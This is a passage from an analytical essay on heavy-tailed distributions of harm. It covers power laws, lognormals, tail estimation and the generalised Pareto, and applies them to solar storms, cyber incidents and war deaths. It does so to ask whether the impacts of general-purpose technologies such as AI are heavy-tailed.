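# Are the impacts of general-purpose technologies heavy-tailed, and does it matter for AI?

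## What a heavy tail is and what counts as a technology's impact

A probability distribution assigns a chance to every possible size of a thing. Its tail covers the rare large values, and the tail is heavy when those values are much more common than they would be if sizes bunched around an average. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the height of American men as an example of bunching. The average is about 180 cm, and even the most extreme heights differ from it by no more than a factor of two or so. The paper contrasts this with the populations of American cities, towns and villages, which have a heavy-tailed distribution. The average in the 2000 census was 8,226, which is nearly useless as a description because a large share of Americans live in a few places hundreds of times bigger.

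The question is whether the harm from technologies has this shape, especially for technologies that affect the whole economy, such as electricity or artificial intelligence (AI). If it does, the next question is whether that should change anyone's decisions.

People usually estimate how dangerous something is by averaging the harm in its record. If the tail is heavy enough, a record of a few quiet decades leaves out the events that do most of the damage, so the average is almost always too low, except just after a disaster, when it is far too high. How much to spend on prevention, and whether to wait for evidence of danger before acting, then depend on events that nobody has yet seen. If the tail is light or only mildly heavy, insuring against accidents and tightening the rules after each one works tolerably well, and extra caution gives up benefits for little in return. *Long-Tailed and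 Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to an AI safety textbook, treats tail events as important for identifying and managing the risks of AI. But "heavy" and "impact" each have several meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about these questions.

### Three kinds of tail

Let X be the number of people that one event kills. The survival function, S(x), is the chance that X is at least x. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as x grows, and how fast it falls determines how heavy the tail is.

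In an exponential tail, each fixed increase in x cuts the survival function, the chance of exceeding x, by the same factor. If going from 10 deaths to 60 cuts it by a factor of two and a half, so does going from 1,000 to 1,050. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function eventually falls more slowly than every exponential.

In a power-law tail, multiplying x by a given number always divides the chance of exceeding x by the same factor. The formula is S(x) = (x/m)^(−alpha), where S(x) is that chance, m is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and alpha is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the chance by 2^alpha, whether the doubling is from 10 deaths to 20 or from a million to two million. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. The minimum m matters in practice because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, as Clauset and his coauthors point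 out.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, lies between exponentials and power laws. Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the distribution counts as heavy-tailed. But each time the quantity doubles, the probability of exceeding it shrinks by a larger factor than at the previous doubling, and the tail eventually drops below every power law.

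It helps to see the three side by side. Suppose every event kills at least 10 people, and suppose the three curves agree that a fifth of events kill 100 or more. (The lognormal column uses the upper half of a lognormal with a median of 10.)

| Deaths in one event | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, alpha 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 50 million | 1.0% | 4.0% |
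| 10,000 or more | less than 1 in 10^77 | 1 in 8,400 | 0.8% |
| 1 million or more | effectively zero | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 3,200 |

The exponential diverges from the others almost immediately. The lognormal and the power law stay fairly close up to 1,000 deaths and would be hard to tell apart using a record of fifty events, but at a million deaths they differ by a factor of about two million. So the choice between two heavy-tailed curves can matter as much as the choice between a heavy tail and a light one, and it matters most for event sizes on which there are no data.

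The exponent matters just as much. Under a power law with the same minimum of 10 deaths, the chance that an event kills 10,000 or more people is 1,000^(−alpha), because 10,000 is a thousand times the minimum. That chance is about 0.8% if alpha is 0.7 and one in a million if alpha is 2. If ten events that kill at least 10 people happen every year, one that kills 10,000 or more happens about once in 13 years in the first case and once in 100,000 years in the second. Alpha is hard to estimate from a short record.

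Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density (the curve whose area gives probabilities) instead of the survival function's exponent, which is smaller by exactly 1. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) warns of this ambiguity. When Clauset and colleagues write that the exponent typically lies between 2 and 3, they mean the density's exponent, so alpha as used here typically lies between 1 and 2. All exponents below are for the survival function.

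### When the average stops meaning much

The average of the earlier power law, with its minimum of 10 deaths, is the sum of the contributions from events that kill 10 to 100 people, 100 to 1,000, and so on. With alpha at 2, each band adds a tenth of what the band below it added, and the total settles at 20 deaths per event. With alpha at 0.7, each band adds twice what the band below it added, so the sum grows without limit, because bigger events don't get rarer fast enough to offset their size. The boundary between a finite and an infinite average is at an alpha of 1, where every band adds the same amount.

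So the mean is infinite when alpha is 1 or less. The same reasoning with squared sizes shows that the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. Mark Newman's survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives both results and gives some examples. Its exponents, converted to survival form, give an alpha of about 0.83 for the peak intensity of solar flares, which therefore has no finite mean. For the populations of US cities, alpha is about 1.3, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, whatever its parameters.

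When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of one sample is no guide to the average of the next. Newman explains that any finite sample, such as the flares on record, has a finite average, but that these averages vary widely from sample to sample and are occasionally huge.

The largest value in the sample drives this. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Potters show in their textbook *Theory of Financial Risk* that the largest of N draws from a power law grows like N^(1/alpha). Out of 10,000 draws with a scale of 1, the largest is around 450 if alpha is 1.5 and around a hundred million if alpha is 0.5. From an exponential with a mean of 1, it would be about 9. This growth also explains why the mean doesn't exist when alpha is below 1. If it did, the sum of N draws would grow in proportion to N, but the largest draw alone grows faster than that, and the sum is at least as large as the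 largest draw.

In the running example with alpha at 0.7, the worst of 100 events typically kills about 7,000 people, the worst of 1,000 about 190,000, and the worst of 10,000 about five million. Each new record raises the average, so the average keeps rising as data accumulate instead of settling at a fixed value.

When alpha is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a true mean and the sample average approaches it slowly. The standard formula for the margin of error does not work because it requires a finite variance. Averages can converge slowly even when the variance is finite. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many observations an average needs to be as stable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. A power law with an alpha of 3, which has a finite variance, needs 543. With an alpha of about 1.14, the exponent behind the popular rule that 20% of people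 own 80% of the wealth, it needs over a billion more observations than the bell curve does.

Taleb's measure is also useful for the lognormal, which he calls "neither thin nor fat tailed". The lognormal behaves like a bell curve when the spread of its logarithm is small, and much like a power law, in any realistic sample, when that spread is large. With a spread of 3, the mean is 90 times the median, so the average of nearly every modest-sized sample will fall far below the true mean. Taleb therefore thinks the old dispute over whether wealth is lognormal or power-law matters little in practice. That seems right for averages over the range of the data but wrong for extrapolation, as the bottom row of the table above suggests.

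No event can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths per event is finite, even where a power law without a ceiling would make it infinite. But when alpha is below 1, an estimate of the mean depends mainly on the assumed worst case. With alpha at 0.7, a minimum of 10 deaths and a ceiling of eight billion, the mean is roughly 15,600 deaths per event, while the median is 27. Lowering the ceiling to eight million reduces the mean to about 1,900 and leaves the median unchanged. With alpha at 2, by contrast, the mean is 20 under either ceiling.

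A few huge events make up most of the total in only some heavy-tailed distributions, though people often describe heavy tails this way. By Newman's formula for the share of the total that belongs to the largest cases, the worst 1% of events account for about two thirds of all the harm when alpha is 1.1, 10% when alpha is 2, and under 5% when alpha is 3. All of these distributions are heavy-tailed by the definition above. They share a weaker property, which probabilists call the principle of a single big jump. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes this principle for a sum of two terms. If the sum is exceptionally large, one term is responsible for nearly all of it in the heavy-tailed case, whereas both contribute about equally in typical light-tailed cases. A very bad year is then a year with one very bad event in it, but whether such years dominate the long-run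 total depends on alpha.

### What a general-purpose technology is

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" to explain why a few technologies seem to drive growth across whole economies. Their paper on these "engines of growth" circulated from 1992 and was published in a journal in 1995. They argued that such a technology spreads to many sectors, keeps improving, and makes further invention more rewarding in the sectors that adopt it.

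In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history, from the domestication of plants through the wheel, printing, the steam engine and electricity to the Internet and nanotechnology. The list includes neither AI nor nuclear power. Their later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, restates the criteria. The technology must develop together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers do with the chips they help to design. It must make possible a stream of later inventions, some of which reshape the economy and usually politics and society too. It must also have a wide range of applications and no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen. Such a technology typically starts out crude and comes to meet the criteria as it develops. The electronic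 computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but there is no obvious date in between when it began to.

The boundaries of the category are unclear, as critics have pointed out. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships are on the list when screws, which go into almost any machine, are not. He suspects a confusion between an input that many products need, like electric power, and a single service with many customers, like shipping. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. Bekar and his coauthors accept that membership is a matter of degree, but defend the category as an abstraction that helps in modelling growth. That defence is reasonable for growth theory, but nobody designed the category to capture how technologies cause harm, so its members may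 not resemble each other in that respect.

The definition deliberately leaves out effects. Bekar and colleagues argue against defining general-purpose technologies by their impact on the economy, because we could then no longer ask what that impact is. Their example is the laser, which meets all their criteria and is used everywhere from shops to hospitals, but caused no great economic disruption because it fitted into the existing economy. By the same logic, we can't infer from AI being a general-purpose technology how much damage it might do, or what shape the distribution of its impacts has.

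Economists mostly accept that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* uses AI and the Internet as its two examples, but stresses that each such technology brings a distinct benefit and that these differences affect who adopts it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare generative AI with two types of innovation that have long-lasting effects on productivity growth: general-purpose technologies and "inventions in the method of invention". They say its effect on labour productivity is still uncertain.

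### Four things that "impact" can mean

The sentence "the impacts of general-purpose technologies are heavy-tailed" can be a claim about at least four different quantities.

One measure of a technology's impact is the severity of a single event, such as how many people an explosion killed or how much money a computer worm cost. The distribution is then over events.

Another measure of impact is lifetime harm, which is all the harm a technology causes from its invention until people stop using it. Each technology, such as electricity, is one data point in this distribution.

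A technology's net effect is its lifetime harm weighed against its benefits. Someone deciding whether to have the technology at all would most want to know this.

The last is a forecast, meaning the probabilities a person assigns to the possible outcomes of a technology that nobody yet understands well. Because this distribution describes a person's knowledge, two sensible people can have different ones, and it can change overnight even if the technology doesn't.

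Almost any combination of these can be heavy-tailed while the others are not. A road crash seldom kills more than a few dozen people, so event severity for motor vehicles has a low approximate ceiling. Yet crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, which puts the car's lifetime harm far above that of technologies with much more spectacular accidents. If some technologies have a thousand or a million times as many users as others, lifetime harm can be heavy-tailed across technologies even when no single accident is large.

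Accidents with heavy-tailed severity can also add up to a predictable total. Suppose severity follows a power law with an alpha of 3 and a minimum of 10 deaths, and the technology has 10,000 accidents in its lifetime. The total will typically be within 1% of 150,000 deaths, and an insurer could treat it as a known cost. (The far tail of the total is still strictly a power law, but it is so improbable that it hardly matters.) If alpha is 0.7 instead, the total is no longer predictable. After 100 accidents there is about a 3% chance that it exceeds a million deaths, and if it does, one accident will very likely have caused most of them.

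A technology's net effect also depends on how its benefits relate to its harms. If every use did ten times as much good as harm, the net effect would never be negative, however heavy-tailed the harms were. If benefits are independent of harms, they can outweigh the harms on average, but they don't make the tail of large net losses any thinner. If harms and benefits both have infinite means, the expected net effect is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Putting a ceiling on each makes the expected net effect finite, but its value then depends on the two ceilings, for the same reason as before.

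The forecast is the easiest one to misread, because it can have a heavy tail even when the severity of accidents does not. Suppose engineers have established that the severity of a new technology's accidents has an exponential tail, which is light, but nobody knows how steeply it falls. A forecaster might represent the unknown rate of decay with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown positive number. Averaging the exponentials over that distribution gives S(x) = (1 + x/b)^(−a), the probability that an accident's severity exceeds x, where a and b are the parameters of the gamma distribution. The tail of this is a power law with alpha equal to a, and it is heavy only because the forecaster doesn't know the rate of decay. Each accident the forecaster observes raises a by 1, so after fifty accidents alpha is above 50 and the tail is, for practical purposes, no longer heavy.

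A forecast for AI can therefore be heavy-tailed even if AI accidents turn out to be light-tailed, so reporting such a forecast is not a finding about accidents. Someone can also accept that an older technology's recorded accidents follow a power law without making a heavy-tailed forecast for a different technology.

Most of the data concern event severity. The collections that Newman and Clauset's group analysed include solar flares, earthquakes and power outages, with one entry per event, and registers of industrial accidents work in the same way. Such data are easier to collect for events, which usually have a date and sometimes an agreed death toll, than for general-purpose technologies, which have neither. Bekar and his coauthors stress that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, rarely with a definite beginning or end, and that one such technology enables the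 next, as electricity helped to make the computer possible and the computer the Internet. The losses from a cyberattack could therefore be attributed to the Internet, the computer or electricity. The choice is partly a convention, and attributing the losses to all three would count them three times.

Even if researchers agreed on a figure for the lifetime harm of every technology on the 2005 list, they would have only 24 observations, several of them for prehistoric technologies. By Taleb's reckoning, an average from a sample that size would be less stable than one from his benchmark of 30, even if lifetime harms followed a bell curve. If they followed a power law as mild as alpha 3, he would require more than 20 times as many observations as the list provides. Whatever the records of single events show, applying them to whole technologies requires a further argument.

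## How to tell whether data have a heavy tail

Researchers traditionally look for a power law by plotting the logarithm of events' frequency against the logarithm of their size. If the sizes follow a power law, the plot is a straight line, and its slope gives the exponent. Researchers have used this method since Vilfredo Pareto studied wealth at the end of the nineteenth century.

Clauset and colleagues tested this method by fitting straight lines to histograms of 10,000 numbers drawn from a power law with an alpha of 1.5. One common kind of histogram gave an alpha of 0.39 and another gave 0.19 (after subtracting 1 from the exponents they print), with margins of error far too small to account for the difference. Either estimate would make a harm with a finite mean appear to have an infinite one. A straight line also doesn't establish a power law, because 100 draws from a lognormal, or even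 from an exponential, can look roughly straight on the same kind of graph.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" proposed the now-standard procedure of choosing a lower cut-off, estimating the power law's exponent, alpha, from the data above it, testing whether the power law fits, and comparing it with other distributions.

### Estimating alpha

The estimate uses only the events at or above the cut-off m, the size at which the power law is supposed to start. If there are n of them, with sizes x₁ to xₙ, then

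alpha = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

and the standard error is about alpha divided by the square root of n. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the alpha that makes the observed sizes most probable. Statisticians also know it as the Hill estimator. When many events lie far above the cut-off, the logarithms are large and alpha comes out small.

An invented sample has ten losses, in millions of dollars: 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 45, 80, 150, 400 and 3,000. With the cut-off at 10, the logarithms add up to 18.06, so alpha is 10/18.06, or 0.55, with a standard error of 0.18. Removing the largest loss raises alpha to 9/12.36, or 0.73, but changes the average loss far more, from $376 million to $85 million. Alpha changes less because it uses only the logarithm of the largest loss, which also makes it less sensitive to recording errors. If the 3,000 should have been 30,000, correcting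 it would lower alpha only to 0.49 but raise the average to about $3.1 billion.

Although the estimate of 0.55 is steady, extrapolating from it is less certain. Two standard errors either side give a range of 0.20 to 0.90. Across that range, the chance that a loss of at least $10 million reaches $1 trillion falls from about one in ten to one in 33,000.

The example takes the cut-off as given, but with real data someone has to choose it. A cut-off that is too low includes events that don't follow the power law, which biases alpha, while one that is too high leaves few events to fit. Clauset's group fit alpha at every candidate cut-off, measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and keep the cut-off where that gap is smallest. In a deliberately hard test, this method worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the true cut-off,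 which is more than most records of disasters contain.

An older method is to plot alpha against the cut-off and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest starting with roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the observations. In their example, the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles near 0.85. They warn that some data never produce a flat stretch. In the invented list, raising the cut-off to 20 leaves seven losses and gives an alpha of 0.55 again. Raising it to 80 leaves four losses and gives 0.68, with a standard error of 0.34.

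### Testing the fit and comparing rivals

The formula returns an alpha for any list of numbers, even one that doesn't follow a power law, such as the heights of American men, so the fit needs a separate test. Clauset and colleagues generate a few thousand artificial samples from the fitted power law, refit each one, and measure its gap in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose gap is larger than the real one. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. Unlike in most uses of p-values, a high value counts in favor of the hypothesis being proposed, in this case the power law.

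The ten losses pass the test easily. The largest gap between the observed and fitted curves is about 10 percentage points, and most samples of ten from a true power law have a larger one. But with so few data, passing is weak evidence of a power law. When Clauset's group ran the test on samples of 100 or fewer from a lognormal and from an exponential distribution, those typically passed too.

The last step is therefore to calculate how probable the data are under a rival distribution. The ten losses are 1.6 times as probable under the power law as under the upper half of a lognormal with a median of 10. This difference could easily be due to chance (the p-value is about 0.64). Yet the chance of a trillion-dollar loss is one in 590 under the power law and one in 270,000 under the lognormal.

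If the lognormal's median and spread are both free to vary, it can imitate a power law arbitrarily closely by combining a very low median with a very large spread. Its best fit is then never worse than the power law's. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), a study of amounts held in Bitcoin, points out that a better fit by such a flexible alternative is not evidence on its own.

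Clauset's group applied the whole procedure to 24 real data sets thought to follow power laws, and 17 passed the test of fit. The power law stood out from every alternative in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. The group could rule out the lognormal in only one case, the sizes of files downloaded from the web, but could rule out the exponential in all but three.

It is much easier to show that a tail is heavy than to identify which heavy-tailed distribution it follows, and sometimes the data do not settle even whether it is heavy. Of 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002, the 59 above the best cut-off gave an alpha of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3, and the test could not exclude an exponential, whose tail is not heavy. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) has a similar result for outages at five electricity utilities.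 A power law was plausible for three of them and a lognormal for four, and a direct comparison could not determine which fit better. Clauset and colleagues conclude that in such cases the choice has to rest partly on knowledge of how the events come about.

A power law can also fit well because the data pool different sources. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) reports that tests of travel distances rejected a power law for 53% of individual travellers, but for only 17% of samples of the same size that pooled many people's trips. Disaster records nearly always pool events with different causes, so a power law may fit the whole record without fitting the events from any single cause.

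### Extending the curve beyond the data

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, extended the procedure to estimate how often events larger than any in their data would occur. From insurance claims made in 2020 to 2024, they extracted about 150 cyber incidents that each hit at least two organisations, and measured size by the number of victims. A power law with an alpha of 0.74 passed the test. The lognormal fit slightly better, though not significantly, but they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the MOVEit data theft, the biggest in their data, would occur about once in 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation of that figure was 621 years, which doesn't account for the possibility that another curve is right.

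A dispute about solar storms shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and may knock out power grids. The strongest such storm on record is the Carrington event of 1859. In 2012 the physicist Peter Riley used a power law to estimate a 12% chance of another storm that strong within a decade. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, objected that Riley had assumed the power law without testing it, and reanalysed 373 storms from 1957 to 2014 with a more flexible curve.

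The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. It describes how far events go beyond a high threshold, given that they exceed it. The chance that the excess is larger than w is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with alpha equal to 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. The data can therefore decide whether the tail is heavy, whereas fitting a pure power law assumes that it is.

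A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies using this family. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto curve as the threshold rises. Roodman compares this to the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve for any distribution with a finite variance. But the theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a chosen threshold is high enough. For example, a lognormal has a ξ of zero in the limit but approaches it so slowly that real samples often give a positive ξ.

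Roodman fitted a pure power law, as Riley had, and got a 17.6% chance of a Carrington-sized storm per decade. That was about 50 times the 0.33% given by the generalised Pareto, which had a 95% interval from 0 to 4%. On the graph, the power law's line ran above the data for the strongest storms, which fell away more steeply. Riley (2016), in *Extreme Solar Events*, has since stressed that the estimate depends crucially on the assumed distribution of severity.

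Two years later, Roodman (2017) revised the result in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*. The formulas behind the original interval assumed a large sample, but there had been few very large storms. On simulated data, most methods for computing 95% intervals captured the true value only 85% to 90% of the time. The method that performed best widened the interval to between 0 and 11.6%, just short of Riley's figure, and a separate correction raised the central estimate to 0.70%. The pure power law still looks too pessimistic, but the data do not rule out a risk close to Riley's figure.

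Vasco Grilo, who writes about extinction risk, has cited Roodman's finding as an objection to forecasts that extend a power law for war deaths to human extinction. The objection is sound, but the generalised Pareto doesn't always give the lower number. *Can a war cause human extinction* discusses an analysis of wars since 1816 in which the power law gave a 0.0122% annual chance of a war that kills everyone and the generalised Pareto gave exactly zero. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo 2024) used a different data set, which begins in 1400, and found the reverse, with effectively zero from the power law and 0.035% per year from the generalised Pareto.

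Because the answers varied so much, Grilo gave more weight to power laws fitted to fewer, more extreme years. A fit to the worst 48% of years implies an annual risk of roughly 0.012%, while a fit to the worst 32 years implies less than one in 100 billion. Grilo considers 32 points enough and argues that the most extreme years are the most relevant. Focusing on the most extreme years is reasonable, but they mostly come in runs from the same few wars, so the 32 years provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. Stephen Clare, a researcher whose higher estimate Grilo was criticising, raised this problem. Clare conceded that the higher estimate was probably too high, but distrusted probabilities so small that hardly any evidence about the present could overcome them.

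### The ceiling on harm

Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so a power law for deaths must stop holding above some number. Other harms also have limits. For example, a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

Losses are finite, but Chen and Wang argue for using infinite-mean models because these models often fit the observed range best. They say that if we impose a ceiling or a lighter tail instead, the results depend on the correction we choose and can mislead. This seems right as a description of the data. But to calculate the mean we still need a ceiling, and we can't estimate that ceiling from the data when every event so far has fallen well below it.

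Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a way to do this. Let L be the smallest size of interest and H the ceiling. They replace each size y with

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

which stretches the scale near the ceiling so that H itself moves to infinity. Far below the ceiling almost nothing changes. With H at 7.2 billion people, the world population in 2015, a war that killed 73 million becomes 73.4 million and one that killed a billion becomes 1.08 billion. But 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion.

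The stretched sizes have no ceiling, so one can properly fit a generalised Pareto with a positive ξ to them. Reversing the transformation then gives a distribution for the real sizes, which stops at H and has a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data. If L is also the threshold for the fit, it equals

L + (H − L) e^c c^alpha Γ(1 − alpha, c), with c = alpha × σ/H

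where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard function that statistical software can evaluate.

### Cirillo and Taleb's 565 conflicts

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied the method to war, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applied it to pandemics. The war data cover 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictatorships. To make the centuries comparable, Cirillo and Taleb multiplied each death toll by the ratio of the 2015 world population to the population at the time.

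Above a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. This corresponds to an alpha of about 0.63, with a range of 0.54 to 0.75 at two standard errors either side. Without a ceiling, the mean would be infinite for any alpha in that range. The recorded conflicts above the threshold had an average toll of 17.7 million, about half the shadow mean of 36.9 million. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

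The finding that the shadow mean exceeds the sample average is more reliable than the exact ratio between them. Putting Taleb and Cirillo's published ξ and σ into the formula gives a shadow mean nearer 31 million. The estimate also depends on how the ceiling is treated. With the same ξ and σ, cutting the distribution off abruptly at 7.2 billion gives about 21 million, and counting everything beyond the ceiling as 7.2 billion gives about 34 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer their smooth version because it avoids an abrupt cutoff, which is more a mathematical convenience than a fact about war. All these estimates exceed the sample average.

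The larger uncertainty is about wars deadlier, relative to population, than any in the data. The deadliest on record by that measure, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity. With the published ξ and σ, wars that would kill a larger share account for around 60% of the shadow mean. The calculation is a useful correction to the historical average, but it relies on the same kind of extrapolation that Roodman criticised. If the tail falls off faster than the fitted distribution somewhere between 19% and 100% of the population, the shadow mean is too high.

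Cirillo and Taleb checked how far their result depends on bad or missing records. They randomly deleted up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the resulting samples. It fell below 1 only when the deleted conflicts were mostly giant wars such as the two world wars. They also drew 100,000 samples from the data with replacement, and ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of them. Varying each death toll between historians' lowest and highest estimates barely changed ξ. These checks make it very likely that the recorded part of the tail is extremely heavy. They can't show whether the tail bends beyond the recorded part, because they all use the same list of wars.

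One of their supporting graphs is weaker evidence. It plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold, which should give a rising straight line for a generalised Pareto. Chen and Wang point out that this check doesn't work when the mean is infinite, and the fit to the wars implies an infinite mean before the ceiling is applied. The estimate of ξ comes from maximum likelihood and doesn't use the graph.

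### Missing events and changing conditions

Small events go unrecorded more often than large ones, which makes a tail look heavier than it is. Suppose the list of ten losses had missed ten others of 12 million dollars each. With all twenty, alpha would be 1.01 instead of 0.55, so the mean would have appeared infinite only because records were missing. Setting the cut-off above the size at which events go missing avoids this problem. With a cut-off of 20 million dollars, alpha is 0.55 whether or not the list includes the extra losses. Cirillo and Taleb use a high threshold partly for this reason. They accept that their list omits many ancient conflicts, but think it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa overlooked one that killed a million people.

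Correcting for missing events can itself distort the tail. The conflict catalogue that Grilo used is incomplete for earlier centuries. Its compiler, Peter Brecke, estimated that it contains 3% to 5% of the true deaths for 1400 and about 10% for 1700, but called this little better than a wild guess. Grilo used these estimates to scale up every year's deaths, which multiplies those of the Thirty Years' War by more than ten and makes the early seventeenth century the deadliest period. Before the correction, the deadliest years were those of the world wars. The missing deaths probably belong mainly to small conflicts, in which case the correction inflates the death tolls of the large conflicts that determine the tail.

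Comparing wars from distant periods also requires deciding whether to count deaths in absolute numbers or relative to population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, though the true number could be a tenth of that. The Second World War killed about 73 million. Scaled to the world population of 2015, the rebellion's toll becomes 390 million and the Second World War's 228 million. Rescaling suits questions about the share of humanity at risk, but it assumes that wars grow in proportion to population, and it can make violence appear to decline over time.

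All these methods treat the events as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Cirillo and Taleb tested part of this assumption and found that the timing of large conflicts since 1500 is consistent with a constant rate. But wars that killed at least 5 million people, by unrescaled death counts, have come on average 93 years apart. At that rate, five centuries contain five or six such wars, too few to tell whether the rate has halved.

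Clare doubts that the distribution has stayed the same. Clare thinks machine guns, bombs and globalisation made a war the size of the Second World War possible, and that later weapons have shifted the distribution again. Grilo replies that the means of preventing harm tend to grow along with the means of causing it, and that war deaths as a share of population show no clear trend since 1400. Both could be right about the past, but the lack of a past trend is poor evidence about a weapon that no one has yet used in a war.

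A few dozen events are too few to estimate even basic quantities precisely. Clauset and colleagues advise caution with any estimate of alpha from fewer than about 50 events. If 30 events give an estimated alpha of 1, the standard error is 0.18, so the plausible range is 0.64 to 1.36. At 0.64 the mean depends almost entirely on the ceiling on event size, while at 1.36 it would be finite even without a ceiling. Narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 takes about 400 events. At ten serious accidents a year, that requires 40 years of complete records, and the estimate would be valid only if the technology and the way people used it had changed little over that time.

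## Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks

In the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, and found that their number falls regularly with size. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) reports that one power law describes his quarrels with up to about 1,000 dead and another describes the larger ones. Converted from densities, his exponents give an alpha of about 1.4 for the smaller quarrels and 0.5 for the larger ones. With an alpha of 0.5, wars that are ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, so the few largest wars account for most of the deaths.

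Richardson also argued that wars break out at random, with the same chance of a new one every year. If both claims are right and the odds never change, fifty peaceful years may just be luck.

### Interstate wars since 1823

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on the Correlates of War data, a widely used register. It lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each, not counting civilians. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

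For the 51 wars above a cut-off of 7,061 deaths, alpha is 0.53 (1.53 as a density exponent), with a standard error of 0.07. The power law passes the test of fit easily (p = 0.78), and a constant rate of new wars passes more narrowly (p = 0.13).

Clauset puts the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. This figure is very sensitive to alpha. Putting the fitted values into the power-law formula, with alpha two standard errors higher or lower, gives a range of about 14% to 74%.

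Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, found that the gaps between interstate conflicts also follow a power law. This finding and that of a constant rate could both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because the 2023 model treats each pair of states as a separate series. When many independent series are merged, the combined events look close to random even if each series has many bursts and long pauses.

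Clauset tested whether the decades after the Second World War were unusually peaceful by simulating histories that kept the 95 wars' starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded ones. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has ten large wars from 1914 to 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a stretch as violent as the era of the world wars.

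Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars keep occurring at the post-war rate, it will take another 100 to 140 years for the pattern to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. About 39 of the 95 wars began between 1940 and 2003. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer being large would be about 5%. This second figure is more relevant for someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as nuclear weapons, but it overstates the evidence for someone who chose the date after noticing the quiet.

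### Attacks, battles and whole wars

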